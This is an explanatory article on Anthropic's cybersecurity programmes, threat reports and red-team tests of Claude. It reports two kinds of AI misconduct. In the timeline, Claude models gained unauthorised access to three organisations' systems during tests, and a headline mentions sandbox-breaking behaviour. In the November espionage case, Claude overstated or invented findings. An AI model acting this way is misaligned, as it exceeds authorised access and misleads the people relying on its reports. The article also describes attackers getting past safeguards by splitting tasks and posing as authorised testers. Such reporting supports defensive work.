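# Anthropic's Cyber Mission and the company's earlier cybersecurity work

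## What the Cyber Mission is

The Cyber Mission is a commitment by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to help defenders protect the computer systems the public depends on. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 8 October 2026 as a long-term effort and chose two areas to start with. The first is critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as power, water and transport. Anthropic also includes government systems in this category. The second is open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change for free, and which most other software depends on.

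Anthropic set up the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP) to supply models, on-site engineers and threat research to firms that protect industrial systems. Those firms then find and fix flaws in their customers' equipment. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners, including the security company CrowdStrike and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation.

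OSS Scanner is a free service in which Anthropic's strongest models periodically scan enrolled open-source projects. Anthropic sends the findings to the projects' maintainers without human review. This gets reports to them faster, but Johnson (2026) noted in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that it also means some may be inaccurate.

Anthropic announced the Cyber Mission six months after starting Project Glasswing, in which it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos, its line of models with the strongest cyber abilities, for defensive work. The partners found a great many flaws, but Anthropic conceded, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because checking and repairing flaws had turned out to be much harder than finding them.

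### One flaw in a water pump

Suppose a town gets its water through a pumping station. A small industrial computer, called a controller, starts and stops the pump and keeps the pressure in the pipes below a safe limit. Engineers can change that limit from a control room, but because of an oversight in the software, the controller applies a new limit without checking who sent it.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. It does no harm by itself, and the pump may run for fifteen years before anyone notices it. An exploit is code or a method that uses the vulnerability, in this case a short program that sends the controller a dangerous limit. Until the manufacturer learns of the flaw, it is also a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare. Anthropic's *Project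 Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

Now a security researcher finds the missing check. Publishing it before a fix exists would warn the town, but it would also tip off attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishes it after an agreed time. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it held back the details of many unfixed flaws and published a cryptographic hash of them instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can confirm that the two match.

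The manufacturer's first job is triage, which means checking whether the reported vulnerability is real, new and serious. An engineer tries to reproduce the fault on a spare controller and searches older reports for duplicates. She then judges how serious it is, which depends on whether anyone on the internet can reach the controller or only someone already inside the station's network, and on whether a mechanical relief valve would save the pipe anyway. Dismissing a false report can take as long as confirming a true one, and flaws found by AI models have piled up at this stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning important software projects produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

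If the flaw passes triage, the manufacturer writes a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code, and the water utility installs it. A long time can pass between those two steps. The delay is dangerous because a careful reader can learn from the patch what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, lists racing to attack systems whose owners have not yet installed a new patch as a habit of opportunistic criminals.

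A number of "vulnerabilities found" can therefore refer to raw candidates, flaws that people have confirmed, or flaws that someone has fixed. A finished patch doesn't protect the town until it is running in the pump. According to Johnson, Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching and to develop new security architectures and coding standards. That would help with the manufacturer's share of the work, but not necessarily with the utility's, at least for equipment like this.

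### Why a pump is harder to protect than a laptop

The controller is operational technology (OT), which means the controllers, control software and networks that run physical equipment. Office IT handles information such as email, payroll and customer records. The two can share much of the same hardware and software, but their owners have to treat them differently.

Industrial control systems are harder to patch than office laptops. They run for decades, and operators often cannot take them offline for patching, so known flaws can stay open for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water*). The town's controller may have outlived the team that programmed it, or even its manufacturer, in which case no patch will ever come. If a patch does come, the utility may have to stop the pump to install it, which cuts off the water unless there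 is a second pump. A faulty patch may also crash the controller and interrupt the water supply. Ideally, a utility would test the patch on identical equipment first, but a small one may not own any.

Attacks on critical infrastructure can also cause physical harm. An intruder in an office network can steal or scramble data, which may ruin a company, but good backups undo much of the damage. They can't repair physical damage such as a burst water main. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* notes that cyberattacks have already severely affected power grids and fuel pipelines and have breached water systems. The difference is one of degree, since an attack on a hospital's ordinary computers can also put lives at risk.

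These problems limit what better flaw-finding can do for a pumping station. Besides patching, operators can cut the controller off from the internet or watch the network for commands that no engineer would send, but both take skilled staff, and Anthropic itself wrote of "severe resource shortages" among defenders. Sabin said it was unclear how the CIDP's partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix," Anthropic wrote, in a passage that both Constantin and Johnson quoted. The company claims only that models can help find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them.

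### Dual use

Everything that helped the researcher with the pump would also help an attacker. The attacker would read the same code, notice the same missing check, and might even write the same short program, but to burst the pipe rather than to convince the manufacturer. People in the field call such skills dual use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) similarly says that the capabilities a security team uses to find and fix a vulnerability can also help a malicious actor exploit it.

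So a company can hardly build a model that finds flaws only for defenders. (Writing patches favours defenders more, since an attacker has little use for a good patch.) But the company can decide who gets the flaw-finding skill and when. Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, while organisations that pass its vetting get models with fewer restrictions. The safeguards sometimes block harmless requests from ordinary programmers, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce these errors.

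Restricting access can only give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner". If that is right, the value of the head start depends on how many repairs defenders complete before it ends, which may be few for equipment whose owners patch it only once in several years.

There is some evidence so far that the restrictions work on the models they cover. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Mythos or the related Claude Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers it caught were using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less powerful and more widely sold. But Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, and these attackers still did serious damage, including stealing hundreds of thousands of national identity records.

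### The work behind the announcement

The Cyber Mission grew out of about a year and a half of earlier work, which had three strands.

One is the series of threat reports, in which Anthropic describes malicious uses of Claude that it detected and stopped. They come from Threat Intelligence, which Anthropic (2025) described as a dedicated team that investigates real cases of misuse. The team gives each group it observes misusing AI a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. It also tries to estimate uplift, or how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Anthropic says the cases represent the most notable and novel activity it has seen rather than typical misuse, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with Claude than of how often they do it.

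Anthropic also researches Claude's own cyber abilities, through its Frontier Red Team. In security, a red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's task as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do and to anticipate what comes next. The team has entered Claude in hacking competitions and worked with a US national laboratory on simulated attacks against a water treatment plant. This work was mostly measurement at first, but by October 2025 the company had begun to act on the results. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that it had invested in making Claude better at finding, analysing and repairing vulnerabilities.

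Controlled access for defenders came last, beginning with Project Glasswing and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which vets security professionals and gives them models with fewer cyber restrictions. Two days before announcing the Cyber Mission, Anthropic expanded the CVP to three levels of access and said that existing Glasswing members would move to one of them. The Frontier Red Team also contributed to this work. It published the technical details of Claude Mythos's early finds, and OSS Scanner is on its website.

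Anthropic wrote most of this record and sells the models it describes, so the few counts from outside the company are especially valuable. The findings are still worth taking seriously, and many are unflattering to the company.

### Main steps, March 2025 to December 2026

- 7–17 March 2025: Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, a hacking contest aimed at high-school students, Anthropic reported.
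- 19 March 2025: Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) put its models near, and sometimes above, undergraduate level in cybersecurity.
- 23 April 2025: Anthropic published its first threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).
- Summer 2025: Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water plant, as Anthropic later described.
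- August 2025: Anthropic published its second threat report.
- 3 October 2025: Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the larger Opus 4.1 at discovering code vulnerabilities.
- November 2025: A third threat report described autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.
- 2 June 2026: Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).
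- 3 June 2026: Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted a year of AI-enabled attacks by a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.
- June 2026: Anthropic began a programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, Constantin reported.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.
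- 10 September 2026: Anthropic published its first threat report since November 2025.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic expanded the CVP.
- 8 October 2026: Anthropic announced the Cyber Mission, with the CIDP and OSS Scanner.
- 10 November 2026: Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covered the newest Mythos model.
- 11 November 2026: Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities from seven months of Glasswing, reported Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.
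- 2 December 2026: Anthropic published a joint statement on the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, listed in Anthropic's *Security*.

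## The threat reports of 2025

Anthropic published threat reports for March, August and November 2025, although the March report came out in April. The reports are the company's main public record of how people misused Claude that year.

### How Anthropic makes a threat report

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, threat reports start with leads from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. The detection tools include classifiers, which automatically screen users' requests and Claude's answers for signs of harm. Another tool, Clio, protects users' privacy while finding patterns across large numbers of conversations, which can help when no single conversation looks suspicious.

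Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows how varied the leads are. The team found a Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio. Public reporting led it to accounts that North Korean IT workers were using, and private tips from partners led it to more. Automated checks caught another North Korean group as it signed up in October 2024. The checks blocked two of its four accounts, and the group abandoned the other two without sending Claude any requests.

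Investigators then review the activity to work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. After finding a criminal who sold ransomware, for example, it added ways to detect people uploading or altering malware. It also shares some findings with governments, other companies and the public. Warning victims matters at least as much as banning accounts, because a ban doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network.

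Outsiders can check only a little of this. The public can't read the original conversations, and the prompts and ransom notes in the August report are simulations that Anthropic's staff wrote for illustration. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that the company had not published technical indicators such as internet addresses. Some of the crimes left traces elsewhere. The ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums, and the FBI had already described the North Korean employment scheme. Outsiders can use such traces to confirm that a crime took place, but not to determine how much of the work Claude did.

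### March: help with writing code

The most novel case in the March report was a political influence operation that used Claude to run over a hundred fake social media accounts. The cyber cases were more modest. In one, a skilled developer used Claude to rewrite and extend software that collected leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these techniques also had legitimate uses. In another, a novice progressed from simple scripts to malware that would normally take much more expertise. A group of scammers also posed as hiring managers to deceive job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe, and had Claude polish their English.

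People still had to carry out any attacks themselves. Anthropic could not confirm that the developer had got into a camera, that the novice had used the malware on anyone, or that the fake recruiters had fooled any applicants. These cases are therefore evidence of what people could build with Claude, not of harm done. The novice's case is more worrying than the camera one, because the camera developer was skilled and could probably have managed without Claude.

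Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, later recalled in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that attackers in March were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to try to build malware or phishing messages.

### August: extortion, and a campaign in Vietnam

The main case in August involved a criminal, GTG-2002, who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run code on a user's computer. In about a month, the operation hit at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

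Claude looked for vulnerable entry points to networks, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through them. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were generally between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It did not report whether any victim had paid.

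It is less clear how much the criminal did. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions, which included preferred methods and a false claim to be an authorised security tester, but Claude made some decisions itself, such as which data to take. In an August interview with The Verge that OODA Loop excerpted, Klein described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". By November Anthropic was stressing that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in this operation. These descriptions leave different impressions, but they can both be true if Claude worked at every stage under close direction.

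The August report also contains the only case from 2025 that Anthropic described as targeting critical infrastructure. Over nine months, an attacker whom the company judged to be Chinese used Claude against organisations in Vietnam. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped steal passwords, and analysed what the attacker had found. Anthropic saw Claude used for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The attacker still ran the campaign and used Claude as an adviser and programmer.

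Anthropic wrote in its full report that the attacker "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, but in the summary published with it, Anthropic (2025) described only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The full report is more detailed and probably the better guide. Anthropic thought the purpose was most likely spying, and it mentioned no outage or physical damage. Its investigators found the attacker through ad hoc hunting rather than routine screening, which may help explain why the campaign lasted nine months. They then shared intelligence with the authorities and set up new detection systems.

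Several smaller cases, like that of the March novice, involved people who relied on Claude for technical work. In March nobody could show that the novice's malware had been released, but by August similar malware was on sale or in circulation. A UK-based seller, GTG-5004, offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200, though the seller apparently could not write its encryption without Claude. The Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write the malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The North Korean workers used Claude to pass interviews and then to do the jobs, and their wages went to the regime.

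### November: a suspected Chinese state campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it called GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four. Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government, but would not comment on whether they had tried.

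The attackers built a software framework that split each operation into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked like routine technical work. The attackers also claimed to be employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests, much as the extortionist had claimed to be an authorised tester. This illustrates the dual-use problem, because a hired tester and an intruder make many of the same requests. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

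A person chose the target of each operation. Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities and prepared an exploit, then waited for a person to approve its use. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold in the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and searched for valuable data. In an example of a database theft, it worked for two to six hours, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take. Claude also kept notes so that other operators could continue the work.

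Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In the shorter summary of the report, it put human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. In December, Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a preliminary estimate of how much Claude had helped, comparing its contribution to the work of a ten-person team with one human manager (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

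However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, and Graham testified that its techniques were already familiar to security practitioners.

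Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. It spent another ten days tracing the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them, and notifying victims and authorities. By then the attackers had stolen sensitive information in some cases. There were also signs that they had handed their access to other teams, so the bans may not have ended every intrusion.

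### Doubts about the November report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Their most practical complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explained that these are traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Without them, a company could not tell whether the same group had attacked it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report had nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described.

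Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This sharing answers the charge that Anthropic withheld the evidence from everyone, but does little to help a small hospital or water utility outside those agreements. The Stack pointed out that another company, the security firm Volexity, had published indicators in its October report on suspected China-linked hackers using AI. Anthropic published indicators for some cases in its September 2026 report.

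Researchers also disputed how autonomous the campaign had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept because the errors people had to correct suggested advanced automation rather than autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought critics overlooked the AI's role in coordinating them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools.

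Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He said this was why Anthropic had not called the operation "fully automatic or fully agentic". The company had nevertheless described it as a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention", which is easy to misread without knowing that people had built the framework beforehand.

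Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers tactical work once the framework was running, and Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Claude's share would be lower if the estimate included building the framework, and higher if it counted only hours, since the operators worked for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time in the two examples above. The estimate is therefore plausible as a rough description of the attacks, but it doesn't measure how much of the whole campaign AI could have carried out alone.

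The link to China is harder for outsiders to assess. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic's report had not explained the link. Klein afterwards cited similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, as well as targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a Chinese one, and wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry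 out cybercrimes*.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests here, but it also admitted in the report that spies had got past its safeguards. MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue, but this isn't independent confirmation, because *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites Anthropic's own report as the source.

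On balance, the criticism casts more doubt on the report's usefulness and some of its wording than on its central finding. None of these critics produced evidence that the campaign didn't happen, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath. Several of the critics accepted that AI had coordinated much of the work, and disagreed mainly about how impressive that was.

### What changed, and how much concerned critical infrastructure

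Over the year, the most advanced known misuse of Claude went from writing tools to operating them inside victims' networks, and then to carrying out long sequences of steps between human approvals. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. Anthropic had to change its risk assessments as a result. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the November group used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers. The group therefore stood out mainly for the way Claude linked the techniques together.

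The progression was probably less tidy than it looks in the reports, which cover only striking cases that Anthropic had found. The Vietnamese campaign, for instance, must have begun before the March report came out, because it had lasted nine months by August. Still, by September 2026 Anthropic had seen the way of working reported in November among every class of attacker it investigated.

Critical infrastructure was a fairly small part of this evidence. The Vietnamese case is the clearest example, and the extortionist's victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. GTG-1002 also targeted chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic named only technology companies and government agencies as the types of organisation the group had broken into.

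In all of these cases the attackers wanted information or money. Anthropic reported no case in 2025 of anyone using Claude to tamper with operational technology, such as the controller in the town's pumping station, or to shut down a public service. Spies who get into a telecommunications provider might be able to disrupt it later, but Anthropic did not report that the attacker in Vietnam had tried to.

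## Early tests of Claude as a defender, 2025 to February 2026

While Anthropic's investigators were catching people who misused Claude's cybersecurity skills, the company's Frontier Red Team was testing those skills under controlled conditions. At first the team mainly wanted to measure them. By early 2026 it was using them to find and fix flaws in other people's software.

### Seven competitions

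In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of one set of high-school hacking puzzles to solving nearly all of them. But the puzzles were public, so some answers might have been in Claude's training data. Live competitions had new problems and human entrants to compare Claude with. Anthropic entered Claude in seven between February and June 2025 and published the results that August. In five, teams worked through a fixed set of puzzles. The other two were rounds of a collegiate contest in which each team defended a vulnerable network while the organisers attacked it.

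| Competition | Task | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense, western qualifier | Defence | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | Puzzles | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human | Puzzles | 30th of 161 |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense, western regional | Defence | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Puzzles | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier | Puzzles | Solved none |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | Puzzles | 39th of about 180 |

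Anthropic wrote that Claude had often placed in the top quarter, which it did in three of the seven contests. Claude solved easier problems very quickly. At the Airbnb contest it solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour and climbed to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. The best human teams were furthest ahead at the hardest events, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70 per cent of the teams there.

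The two defensive contests are closer to the Cyber Mission's purpose, but they are weaker evidence. In the qualifier, the attackers went easier on Claude than on the students. In the regional round, Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras, because Anthropic could not reproduce that part of the set-up. Claude also failed in ways a person wouldn't. One server played an aquarium animation to anyone who logged on, and the pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task. Keane Lucas, an Anthropic researcher, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) that a human could have stopped the animation with a keystroke.

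Based on the results, Anthropic expected defenders to have a harder time than attackers in the near term, because Claude could already automate simple break-ins and an attacker has to succeed only once.

### Training Claude for defence

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic had a small research team deliberately improve some of Claude's cyber skills, which until then had been a by-product of making it a better general assistant. The team concentrated on finding flaws in code, patching them, and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware.

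Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real open-source projects. The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5 per cent of the projects on a single attempt, compared with about 2 per cent for Sonnet 4, and in more than a third of them when it had 30 attempts. On a related task, reproducing flaws that people had already found, 30 attempts cost only about $45.

Claude was less successful at patching flaws. A patch has to remove the flaw without changing anything else the program does, and Claude often has to guess what the program is meant to do. Only 15 per cent of its patches matched the ones people had written. Claude graded the patches itself, and the figure may be too low because a flaw can have several correct fixes. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the model's abilities did not yet match those of security professionals.

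### The water plant experiment

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy lab, used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a model water treatment plant. They and Anthropic made the work public in January 2026.

The researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders re-create a particular attack to check whether their defences would stop it. After a real attack, other organisations usually receive only a written description. Turning it into an attack they can run may take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Errors still tend to appear each time they repeat the attack, and someone has to fix them by hand. A company that has paid for this work has little reason to share the result with others who might face the same attack.

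The plant, which Anthropic called a simulation, is a working scale model that PNNL built with real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, and the kinds of controllers found in a typical American plant. Only the water treatment is simulated, with air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect water. The laboratory runs the model for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Researchers can make a tank overflow, or leave the operators unsure what the plant is doing, without cutting off anyone's water.

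The PNNL team built an AI agent called ALOHA around Claude. A person describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA works out the steps, runs them against the target in an isolated environment, and tries to correct its mistakes. It works alongside Caldera, MITRE's free software for emulating attacks, which automates part of the process but requires people to enter many settings.

ALOHA took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps, which PNNL estimated would normally take weeks. If that means even two forty-hour weeks, ALOHA was more than 25 times faster than the estimate. PNNL did not report a direct comparison with a human team. It also wrote that defending the plant took three hours, which would be a much bigger achievement. The figure probably applies only to reconstructing the attack, because Anthropic used it that way and PNNL compared it with the usual time for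 reconstruction.

Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher on the project, gave another example in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. A ransomware gang's manual of 30 to 40 pages had leaked a few years earlier. Willis said a person had needed 20 to 30 days to rebuild its techniques and make sure they worked, whereas ALOHA could do it in about an hour.

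In one run, a tool the researchers had prepared for Claude failed, and Claude reached the same goal with a different known technique. Anthropic described this as "notable resourcefulness" and expected to see more of it in later models. Such improvisation saves defenders from having to fix the tool, but it could also make the test less faithful. The exercise is meant to copy a specific attacker, and that attacker might never have taken the improvised step.

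Experts still did much of the work. PNNL's staff had built the plant, designed ALOHA and written many of its tools. Someone had to supply a description of the attack and guide the agent, and defenders had to strengthen the plant's protections between rounds. Loc Truong, the data scientist who led the project, claimed only that an expert no longer had to carry out "quite as many operations themselves".

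It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a plant with customers. CISA counts over 153,000 public drinking water systems in the United States, and a model of a typical one can't reproduce all their combinations of old and new equipment. Researchers can also break the model and start again, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a real utility could install a fix without interrupting the supply. It also provides little evidence about whether a utility would have the staff to act on what ALOHA found. The model has no real ozone or ultraviolet treatment, so it can't show exactly what an attack would do to the water. Neither organisation's announcement included a success rate or the number of weaknesses the team had fixed.

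Truong wanted to test ALOHA on other types of systems next. The team also planned to use it on newly patched software, to check that the patch had closed the flaw and that an attacker could not get around it. That could help a utility decide whether a patch is worth an interruption.

Criminals would also want a tool that turns a written description into a working attack. Truong hoped to release ALOHA as open-source software, but Willis was reluctant to promise this because the laboratory would first have to take it through an approval process.

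### Models from Anthropic, equipment from partners

Anthropic concluded that neither side could have run the experiment alone. It supplied the model, and PNNL supplied the expertise and a more realistic test environment than an AI company would have had. Anthropic called this "the central logic" of its partnerships with public bodies. It had worked in a similar way with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to measure and reduce nuclear risks from AI.

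Anthropic announced the CIDP nine months later. It divides the work in much the same way, with the partners supplying knowledge of industrial systems and access to customers' equipment. The PNNL experiment was an early example of this approach but not necessarily the model for it, since Sabin reported that the CIDP built on lessons from Project Glasswing.

### Zero-days in open-source software

ALOHA re-creates attacks that someone has already described, so it would not have found the missing check in the town's pump controller, which nobody knew about. Anthropic next looked for unknown flaws. On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at its Frontier Red Team reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They had started with open-source software because it runs in everything from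 office programs to critical infrastructure, and many of the projects depend on small teams or volunteers with no security staff.

The team gave Claude a virtual computer containing the latest versions of the projects, along with ordinary programming and security tools. It did not tell Claude how to use the tools or give it a special system for finding flaws. The tools included fuzzers, which feed software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. Others had run fuzzers on some of these projects for years, yet Claude found serious flaws in those projects, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades.

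Claude succeeded partly by reading the code and its history. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, both fuzzing and a first look through the code found nothing significant. Claude then read the record of past changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for places where the programmers had not applied it. In CGIF, a library for handling GIF images, the flaw appeared only when compressing an image made it larger, which is rare. Claude understood the compression method well enough to produce such a case. Carlini and colleagues noted that a fuzzer could have run every line of CGIF and still missed the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time the team described them.

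To spare maintainers false reports, the team looked for memory corruption, a type of flaw in which a program damages its own working data. Such flaws are fairly easy to confirm because they usually cause a crash or show up in standard checking tools. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes by importance. Anthropic's security researchers then checked each flaw themselves and wrote patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the numbers grew. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also reported that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated every flaw.

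This makes the figure of 500 much more solid than a count of raw candidates. It also limits what the figure can measure, because many dangerous flaws never cause a crash. The pump controller would keep working normally while it executed a stranger's command. Finding such a flaw requires knowing what the software is supposed to do, and Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on flaws that were easier to verify.

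When the team published its results, it had only begun reporting the vulnerabilities to maintainers. Some of its first patches had been merged, and it was still working with the projects on the rest. Carlini and colleagues warned that the usual 90-day wait before disclosing a bug publicly might not work given the speed and volume of AI-found bugs.

They also expected attackers to want the same abilities. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced probes to detect cyber misuse by monitoring the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. The company said it might block suspicious requests as they arrived, and admitted that this would hinder some legitimate research.

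Some commenters on the technology forum Hacker News dismissed the announcement as advertising. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, replied that the researchers he talked to did not think it was a joke (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that language models are unusually well suited to finding flaws, because flaws follow patterns, models can learn from many public examples, and tools can quickly test whether an idea works. His argument makes the results plausible, but the patches that maintainers accepted are better evidence that at least some of the flaws were real.

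The February results soon looked modest. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reported that in April and May Anthropic credited Claude Mythos with finding 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, and thousands of severe flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Checking each finding by hand became much harder at that scale. By October, according to Johnson, some maintainers had asked Anthropic for everything its models had found in their software, including unreviewed findings.

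## Project Glasswing and controlled access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 found 500 flaws in open-source software, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was also good at turning such flaws into working attacks. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could start fixing flaws before other companies built a similar model.

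### Why Anthropic withheld the model

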